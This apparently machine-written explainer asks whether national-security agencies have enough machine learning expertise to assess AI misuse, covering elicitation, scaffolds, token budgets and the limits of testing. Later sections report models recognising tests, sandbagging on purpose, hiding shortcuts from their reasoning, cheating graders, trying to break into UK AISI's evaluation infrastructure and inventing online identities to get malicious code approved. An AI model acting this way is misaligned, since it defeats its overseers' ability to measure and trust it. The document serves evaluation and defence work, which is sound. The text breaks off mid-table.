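# Do national-security agencies have the machine learning expertise needed to assess AI misuse?

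## What an AI misuse assessment involves and the two kinds of knowledge it needs

An AI misuse assessment is a judgement of how much an AI model could help a person or group cause serious deliberate harm, for example by making a chemical weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies and governments make these assessments, usually before a model's release, and use them to decide who should have access to the model and with what safeguards. The work draws on two kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge covers the weapons, pathogens or attacks and the people who might use them. Machine learning expertise is practical skill in running, testing, modifying and forecasting AI models.

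Few people know both machine learning and the weapons or attacks that an assessment covers. Security agencies (intelligence, defence and nuclear weapons bodies, with the laboratories that work for them) have decades of experience with weapons and attacks. Some of what they know is classified, meaning that a government restricts it by law because its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance, a formal permission granted after a background investigation, may see it. AI companies and a few civilian institutes hold most of the machine learning expertise. How far anyone should trust the agencies' assessment of a model depends partly on whether they have enough of this expertise or can get enough from outside.

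Most of the models at issue are language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write software and draft plans. A model's learning is stored in billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps, so that it can act as an agent that runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does.

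A team that knows weapons but not models can wrongly judge a dangerous model safe. Suppose experienced chemists question a new model in an ordinary chat window. The model refuses some questions and answers others vaguely, and the chemists report that it would not help a poisoner. A more skilled user might rewrite the questions, add a scaffold or fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and get far more out of it. Evaluators call this work elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a skilled and determined user could. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that evaluators who elicit badly risk "significantly misestimating what a model can do".

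The reverse error is a false alarm. People who know models but not weapons may not realise that a high score on a chemistry test reflects textbook knowledge, not the ability to complete the step where real poisoners fail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, notes that inexpensive early benchmarks may suggest dangerous abilities that more realistic tests do not confirm. But either gap in knowledge can cause either error. Testers who lack machine learning expertise can inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same questions they use to report results, and testers who lack weapons knowledge can miss a danger because they never asked about the step that matters.

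A false alarm delays a useful product and takes up the time of scarce specialists. A missed danger seems worse in most cases, especially for an open-weight model, because nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded.

### The steps of an assessment

One worry about AI misuse is that a criminal gang with ordinary computer skills could use a new model to hold a city's water treatment plant to ransom.

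The assessors begin by choosing a threat and describing it in what the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a threat profile. The profile covers the harmful task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how the task would lead to actual harm. This stage depends almost entirely on domain knowledge. For an attack on a plant, for example, somebody has to know how the plant's control systems connect to its office network, what criminal gangs have managed before and where they tend to get stuck. The same ability may need several profiles, because automated discovery of software flaws poses a different threat when a gang uses it than when a foreign state does. The assessors need machine learning expertise to guess which parts of the attack a model of this kind could help with. The institute advises them to study similar models already in use to make this guess.

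Next they write tasks for the model to attempt. Often they cannot test the model's advice for real, because nobody may attack a working water plant or brew a nerve agent, so they build a substitute, such as a simulated plant network or a harmless chemistry problem of similar difficulty. A domain expert has to judge whether the substitute is hard in the same way as the original. A machine learning expert has to judge whether the model may have seen the answers during training, and whether the task is so easy that every recent model solves it. These experts sometimes work for different organisations. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published a benchmark of chemistry risk through a partnership with the Commerce Department's centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine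 how risky a model is in chemistry.

Then the assessors have to obtain the model, which is partly a legal matter and partly an engineering one. They may send questions to the company's servers or run a copy of the weights themselves. They need to know whether the company's safeguards are on and whether they are testing the full version of the model. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science caution that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Classified tests are harder to arrange because questions that contain weapons secrets cannot go to a company's ordinary servers. The model has to run in a secure facility with enough computing power and with staff who both hold clearances and know how to set it up.

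The next step is elicitation, which depends almost entirely on machine learning expertise. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to get the best performance they can from the model through adjusted prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning "or other means". When interpreting the result, evaluators should allow for any additional effort a real attacker could make.

Grading the output can be easy or very hard. In the simulated water plant, a program can check whether the pumps stopped, but a written plan for making a toxin needs a reader who knows whether it would work. Evaluators increasingly use a second language model to grade output against a detailed marking scheme, and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advise them to compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. For a weapons task, those humans must be weapons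 experts. The assessment also needs machine learning expertise, because a score can be a misleading measure of what the model is able to do. A model may succeed by finding a solution file left in the test environment, or fail only because it misread the instructions. Evaluators can discover this by reading the record of what the model did.

A good score does not show whether the gang is better off. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, and the comparison has to include what they already have, such as search engines, older models and criminal software. The most direct way to measure it is a human uplift study, in which researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to do without it, as in a drug trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners of such studies and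 found methodological problems at every stage. Official guidance is also new. The Commerce Department's centre opened its first public draft on the subject for comment on 24 November 2026, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Domain knowledge matters here because a harmful project is a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. A poisoner still needs materials and equipment, and controls on those may do more to prevent harm than any limit on the model. Running the trial also takes skill in experimental design, which weapons experts and machine learning engineers may not have.

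An assessment describes one model at one date, but officials usually also want to know when a cheaper or open-weight model will have the same abilities, and how much attackers will learn about the current model after its release. Forecasting this depends mainly on machine learning expertise, and is imprecise even with it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats the amount of data and computing power used to build a model as a useful rule of thumb, but one with an uncertain relationship to any particular dangerous ability.

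Finally, the assessors may recommend a full release, stronger safeguards, a release to selected users or a delay. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the model may pose in use, with a wider margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. Setting that margin takes both kinds of knowledge, because assessors need to understand weapons and attacks to judge how bad the harm could be, and mostly need to understand models to judge how much a test could have missed.

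### The bodies involved

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects its most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center tests frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Federal bodies have recently begun to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, the name used in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the US nuclear weapons programme and its three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's guide for people considering government work, credits the NSA with some of the government's deepest technical talent in cyber security and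 the three laboratories with deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both of which are domain knowledge.

On the civilian side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's testing centre. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when "super intelligence" was added to its full name. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a civilian government body that tests frontier models.

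Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the models and test them before release. They can also see and change the weights, which outsiders often cannot. Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing agents, also examine models.

### How the United States divided the testing

The Biden Administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) assigned AI misuse assessments to agencies by subject and level of secrecy. Companies took part voluntarily.

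| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | No standing tester: a plan for future tests and a pilot project |
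| Models acting autonomously | US AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of what models could add to offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to work towards nuclear and radiological tests. The department was to build automated tests, an interface for human experts to probe a model, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely. It then had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, with fine-tuning where appropriate. All agencies were to share their results with the AI Safety Institute, which would normally tell a developer if its model could do serious harm.

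The agencies with the secrets therefore had to acquire machine learning expertise quickly. The memorandum described the deep scientific and engineering expertise behind modern AI as largely concentrated in the private sector, and it ordered changes in hiring to address a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government". It did not yet call for regular classified testing of AI for chemical and biological weapons risks. The government first had to settle, among other things, how to keep others from mistaking such tests for weapons development.

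This division of misuse testing lost its legal basis in June 2026, when President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly concerns the government's own use of AI. Its public text has no comparable division and does not mention the Commerce Department, though it provides for a classified annex that may cover more. Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, gives the NSA a leading role in assessing models' cyber capabilities. CAISI has kept much of its former role. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is still committed to leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The future of the nuclear misuse tests is less certain. Horizon found no task for the Department of Energy in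 the executive order, and the department's tasks under NSPM-11 do not include testing companies' models for nuclear misuse.

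## Drawing out what a model can do: prompts, repeated attempts, tools and scaffolding

Test results depend heavily on how well the testers draw out what a model can do, whichever agency has the legal task of testing it. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to the results list of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Assessors who had only the standard setup would have underestimated the model, and they could not have known this from the score alone.

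In the 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues expressed the gain from a better prompt or tool as the increase in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) that would have improved the model by the same amount. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research that puts such gains at five to twenty times the training compute. That range is a rough guide at best. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

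### A model that will attempt the task

The testers first need a version of the model that does not refuse. Commercial models refuse many requests about weapons and hacking, and a refusal gives almost no information about what the model can do. The company can supply a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. If the company will not, testers can reword the request or, if they have the weights, fine-tune the model. An inexperienced team marks each refusal as a failure, so in a simulated attack on a water plant, a model that declines to scan the network at the start scores zero on every later step, including steps it could have done.

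METR (2024) classes refusals as "spurious" failures in its elicitation guidelines, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Other spurious failures are harder to spot. A model may wrongly state that it cannot use the internet, or do half the task and suggest that someone else finish it.

Getting the model to run properly also takes work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes setting up access controls and debugging unfamiliar interfaces for unreleased models. For open-weight models, METR has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and does not keep copies of METR's private tasks. An agency that runs the weights in its own secure facility has to get the settings right itself, and a wrong setting can make the model perform worse without producing an error message.

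Even experienced outside evaluators depend partly on the developer when drawing out what a model can do. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied in part on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and what abilities to expect from the model.

### Prompts and examples

A prompt for an agent has to include the goal, which tools the agent has and how to call them, how much text it can produce before the run ends, and how to submit its answer. It also has to make clear that the agent is working alone. A team new to writing these prompts may write the instructions it would give a colleague, and the agent then stops halfway to ask a question that nobody will answer, which ends the run with a score of zero.

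This can happen even with polished commercial software. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 ran inside Codex, the company's coding tool, and ended many runs with a short report to the user, although there was no user. METR suspected that working without a user was unfamiliar to the model and might have hurt its performance.

Testers can add worked examples to the prompt, each with a question and a good answer. These help most when the answer must take an unusual form, such as commands for an industrial controller. Without them, a model that can solve the problem may still score badly because its answer is in the wrong form. Poor examples can lower a score. If they are all brief, for instance, the model may leave out steps that the grader is looking for.

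It is harder to decide how much help testers should give the model. METR's guidelines allow testers to supply general facts that would help on any task, such as the current date or how the tools work. If a model fails because it lacked a hint specific to one task, the guidelines count that as a real limitation of the model. That seems the right default, because when a chemist supplies the crucial hint, the result partly reflects the chemist's knowledge. But some attackers have that knowledge too, so UK AISI relates its elicitation experiments to different kinds of attacker, who vary in their domain knowledge, their skill with models and the computing power they can afford. A test meant to represent a foreign state's weapons programme should probably allow expert hints that would be out of place in a test about a lone poisoner.

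### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Suppose it has a probability p of succeeding on any one attempt, and no attempt affects another. The probability that it fails all of k attempts is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. A team that tries the task once will almost certainly record that the model cannot do it, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will probably succeed.

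A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. METR makes six attempts at each of its tasks, which works well for estimating a model's overall level across more than a hundred tasks. But a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt on a single task would fail all six attempts 89% of the time. Testers would need 149 failures in a row to say with 95% confidence that the chance was below 2%.

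The number of attempts has already mattered in tests of cyber ability. An attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, involves 32 steps. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* tallies the published results. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and it succeeded in one of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, a single attempt would have had a 90% chance of failing, which would have suggested that this freely downloadable model could not complete the attack. Even ten attempts leave the rate uncertain, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

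The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same each time, and often neither is true. The most common mistake is to use an average over many tasks as if it were the chance of success on each one. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its average was near 50%. With p = 0.5, the formula predicts that five attempts would solve 97% of the tasks, but the model never solved about a third of them. Extra attempts helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

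Several attempts can also fail for the same reason, such as a broken tool or information the model lacks. Outside the laboratory, an attempt can change the target. A water company that notices one failed intrusion may lock the account or disconnect the controller, making a second attempt less likely to succeed.

The attacker also has to recognise when an attempt has succeeded. This is easy in most computer break-ins, where the attacker either has access or does not. It is much harder when a model has produced a hundred recipes for a toxin and only two would work. Someone who cannot tell good recipes from bad would have to make and test them one at a time, using up materials and risking discovery. Deciding how many attempts to allow in an assessment therefore takes domain knowledge as well as statistics.

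### Thinking budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. An agent uses tokens to plan, issue commands and read the results. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before each action. Testers limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025, these limits had little effect on the results of cyber tests, because most models stopped making progress long before reaching them.

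In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular published evidence that this had changed. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the two organisations tested models released before and during November 2025 on private cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field, while the older models gained less. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

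A team that keeps its old token limits will therefore miss some of what a new model can do, especially on the longest tasks, where the model runs out of tokens first. UK AISI's later work found a large effect on time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best current models on cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. An official could reasonably treat those two results as different levels of threat.

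Results also depend on how testers divide a token budget between attempts. No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, even though a single attempt of 50 million might have succeeded. At 10 million tokens, p in the formula above was effectively zero, so more attempts would not have helped.

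More tokens do not always help. Models tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, stopped improving within their usual budgets. UK AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But when METR raised the budget for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens on its mostly software tasks, the model's time horizon barely changed. It is sensible to plot success against budget, because if the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound.

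The cost is modest by government standards. UK AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt at the 50-million limit, and never more than $60. At $10 per attempt, a model that succeeds 2% of the time costs about $500 per success, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Evaluators pay more in total because they run many tasks many times.

### Tools and scaffolds

Under METR's guidelines, a model tested as an agent should at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and have some way to manage a task too long to fit in its memory. A hacking test would normally add the scanning and code-analysis programs that real intruders use. If the testers leave these out, the model has to guess at things it could have looked up or calculated. A faulty tool may be worse, because the model wastes its budget trying to make it work.

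The scaffold controls what input the model receives at each step. The simplest common design is ReAct, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. More elaborate scaffolds divide the work into roles. In METR's Triframe, for example, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

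Memory is an easy part of the design to get wrong. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task soon produces more than that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on the benchmark's puzzle games although it could solve hard mathematical problems. OpenAI staff read some of its attempts and found that the benchmark's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

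The official scaffold was deliberately generic. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason when ranking models, but a misuse assessor should normally want the highest score that an attacker could reach. OpenAI also uses the adapted settings in its own products, so in this respect an ordinary customer already had a better scaffold than the official testers.

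ARC Prize has since reported results for both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for a model released in September 2026, at each setting for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
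| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting made a difference of 45 percentage points with the standard setup and hardly any with the adapted one. Testers with only the standard setup might have decided that the model needed more thinking time and paid for it, when the larger problem was the model's memory. The standard runs also cost more at every setting. These are puzzle games with fixed rules, so the effect may not be the same size in hacking or chemistry.

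The best scaffold also varies from model to model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 percentage points, after excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, but changed GPT-5.5's by only 6. A scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles beat the ReAct scaffold on the harder questions for the Claude models but not for the others. Part of the difference may come from the tools, which were slightly different for ReAct. Still, a team that uses one scaffold for every model will probably underestimate some of them without knowing which.

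### Reading transcripts and running the test again

The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. Much of the skill in elicitation lies in reading transcripts, because a score of zero can mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that the test was broken. When METR compared Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with its own scaffolds, it looked closely at tasks on which the commercial tools had done unusually badly. In some cases the model had given the right answer, but the scoring program had rejected it because of an extra space or line break. METR rescored those runs, which a team looking only at total scores would have recorded as failures.

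In Starace's study, one such fault, in the software that connected the Claude models to the test, spoiled many runs, mostly with the two more elaborate scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold for Opus on the harder questions was 14 points when those runs were counted as wrong answers and 28 points when they were excluded.

Under METR's guidelines, testers first work on a small practice set of tasks. They fix any bugs and refusals, then try to deal with the remaining failures by improving the prompt, the tools or the model's training. They continue until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. Then they run test tasks that they have not used for tuning. If a bug or refusal appears during a test task, they fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as a success. If the model reasons badly about a difficult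 technical point, the result counts as a failure.

Some failures fall between these. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others. METR lets testers either fix such problems whenever they appear or make a reasonable effort to fix them on the practice set and accept those that remain. Applying the rules requires judgement. In 2024, METR described them as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

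The guidelines also include ways for a team to check its own competence, which would be useful to an agency new to the work. The team can run its procedure on a well-known model and compare the score with what others have found. It can test the procedure on a model trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Or it can ask a second team to beat its score. If the second team does so easily, the first has left a large elicitation gap.

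All this takes time even for specialists. METR's full test involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious results. The Biden memorandum gave the Department of Energy 30 days, which would have been enough for a practised team with its tasks and computers ready, but tight for one that was still learning.

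Evaluators can no longer realistically read every transcript by hand. CAISI says manual review may be too slow for agents that work for long periods, and warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. It has built an AI tool to search its old transcripts, mainly for cases where a model cheated. METR also uses a language model to flag suspicious runs, which people then check.

### Whether stronger models need less elicitation

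The need for much of this skill could be temporary, because a strong model can respond well to a clumsy prompt, write its own tools and correct its mistakes. If so, a security agency with good weapons experts might need only a large computing budget and a few competent engineers.

Some recent evidence supports this. METR found no significant difference between its own general scaffolds and the commercial tools Claude Code and Codex, although Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised those tools for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which is about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Extensive work on scaffold design appears to add little on these tasks. METR cautions that its versions of the commercial tools were still rough, and that people mostly use such tools interactively.

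Spending more on computation can also replace some skill. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the person running the model. Since this is easy for both evaluators and attackers, an evaluator who doesn't try larger budgets has less excuse and misses more of what attackers could do.

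There is also evidence that models can do part of the elicitation themselves. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model built custom tools for each puzzle game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Previously, an engineer would have had to write such tools into the scaffold.

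But the elicitation gap has not reliably shrunk as models have improved. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the spoiled runs excluded, this held within the Claude family on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the most capable Claude model gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds. A plausible explanation is that a strong model can do an easy task in almost any setup and needs a good one only near the limit of its ability. Misuse assessments mostly concern tasks near that limit. The models Starace tested are now several generations old, however, and ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made scaffolds matter more.

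Newer results support the same conclusion. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so testing with a fixed amount of computing power can miss more of a newer model's ability. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 37 points higher on the adapted setup than on the standard one, and the gap was still about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The standard setup let GPT-6 Astra choose notes to carry forward, and it kept detailed ones in a shorthand it invented, but they did not make up for the reasoning it lost.

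A model running in a bad scaffold often cannot repair it, because it cannot see or change the faulty software. A second model could, if it had permission to read the transcripts, edit the scaffold and rerun the test. Current agents can often do this kind of software work. UK AISI mentions a recent model that made progress on rebuilding existing programs from scratch, a task that would have taken a human engineer weeks. None of the studies above had a model run the whole cycle, so it is hard to say how close automated elicitation would come to a good human team.

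For now, skill in clever prompting and elaborate scaffold design seems to be losing value. An agency still needs people who know which settings a particular company's model requires, notice when a score is implausibly low, and read enough transcripts to find out why. It could hand more of that work to AI, but it would then have to trust the model doing the elicitation and assume that the model under test is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

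## Telling a real inability from a misleading test result

Even after careful elicitation, a low score can have several causes. Suppose a weapons laboratory gives a new model 50 problems about making a toxin, and the model solves two. It may lack the chemistry knowledge, but it may also have refused, run into a fault in the test environment, recognised the test and behaved differently, or underperformed on purpose. If it had solved 48, the laboratory would have to ask whether the model had seen the answers, cheated on the grading, or passed a test that has little to do with making a toxin. CAISI has noted that many AI evaluations lack a precise account of what the evaluators measured.

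### Refusals and broken tests

Open refusals are easy to count, but vague answers are harder to interpret because a model can produce much the same text whether it is avoiding a subject or lacks the knowledge to answer. One check is to pair each dangerous problem with a harmless one that needs the same chemistry. If the model solves the harmless problems but fails the dangerous ones, a lack of knowledge is probably not the reason.

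A chemist has to write the pairs, but someone who knows models has to work out whether a refusal comes from the model's own training or from a separate program that screens questions and answers. Such a program can block an answer. It can also pass the question to a weaker model, in which case the laboratory has tested the wrong model. A sudden change in style or speed is a clue that this has happened, but asking the company is more reliable.

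Faults in the test environment are easier to find if testers check for them before running the model. They can see whether the grader accepts a solution known to be correct, or ask a person to do the task with the same tools. In July 2026 UK AISI described a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because its staff had accidentally misconfigured it. The model under test tried persistently to cheat. It wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. On an impossible task, a model that does this gets the same score as one that gives up at once.

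A fault in a test may not fully explain its result. IT Brief UK reports on another UK AISI cyber challenge, in which an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to get it approved. Some runs had configuration errors that may have made the task harder, but the institute concluded that the errors did not fully explain the agents' behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

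Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it respects a restriction it could easily get around.

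The figure counts cases in which the model raised the possibility, even if it was unsure or did not act differently. The figure also does not carry over directly to misuse tests, because a model could be more or less suspicious of a chemistry problem.

Evaluators also need to know how often a model suspects a test during ordinary use. A model that suspects a test in 96% of tests and 90% of ordinary tasks can barely tell the two apart. If the rate for ordinary tasks is 2% instead, the model can tell them apart very well, and its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

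In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. The 29% and 96% figures come from different tests, so they do not show a rise. The counting method can also change the result. Some automated testing software can rewind a conversation when the model's output mentions a test, then try a different approach. The rate then depends on whether evaluators count the last version, any version, or an average of them all.

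A model that recognises a hacking test but still tries its hardest gives a valid score for a misuse assessment. The score becomes misleading if the model refuses more often or does badly on purpose. To check for this, evaluators can remove the clues that reveal the test, run it again and compare the scores. They need experience with models to spot clues such as placeholder names or a company network with no employees on it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of being tested. It will therefore become less reassuring when models rarely say they suspect a test.

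Much of this work relies on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and training can accidentally make that record less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

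To detect such a penalty, an outside evaluator has to compare the reasoning with the commands the model ran and ask the developer how it treated the reasoning during training, because the penalty cannot be detected by reading the reasoning. A weapons expert new to AI would have little reason to ask about training.

### Sandbagging

The clearest public evidence that models sandbag, or underperform on purpose, comes from experiments that gave them a reason to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave several models a multiplication test and let them read documents about the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead the developer to remove its arithmetic ability. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%.

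Those models are two years old, and the researchers had shown them the incentive. The experiment shows that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in real misuse tests. Companies now routinely consider sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

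Evaluators can give a model the same questions in different settings, as Apollo Research did, and look for a gap in scores that the difficulty of the questions cannot explain. They can also compare the model's pattern of errors with those of similar models. If a model solves hard problems but fails easy ones of the same kind, the failures need an explanation, though it may be innocent.

A score can also be too low to come from ignorance. On 100 questions with four choices each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average and 12 or fewer about once in a thousand tests. A model that scores 12 probably has some information about the right answers, unless the answer key is wrong or a fault has scrambled the choices.

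These checks are unreliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a UK AISI study, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on the task restored the hidden performance, sometimes with a single correct example. But it also raised the scores of some models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score after training does not prove sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less when assessing misuse, because an attacker could train the model too, and the higher score is the relevant one in either case.

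### Leaked answers and cheating

A model may have read the test questions and their answers during training. Evaluators check for this by comparing its results on published questions and on new ones of similar difficulty. If it solves 80% of the published questions and 50% of the new ones, the lower score is the better guide to its ability. Evaluators also need to know roughly when the developer collected the training data, and whether earlier testers sent the questions to servers whose operators might have kept them. Secret questions help here as long as they stay secret.

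Agents can also cheat during the test. CAISI notes that a model that can write and run code has many new ways to reach an unintended solution. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports what CAISI found when it searched its old transcripts. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. This includes solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

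| Benchmark | What models did | Type | Runs that succeeded through cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
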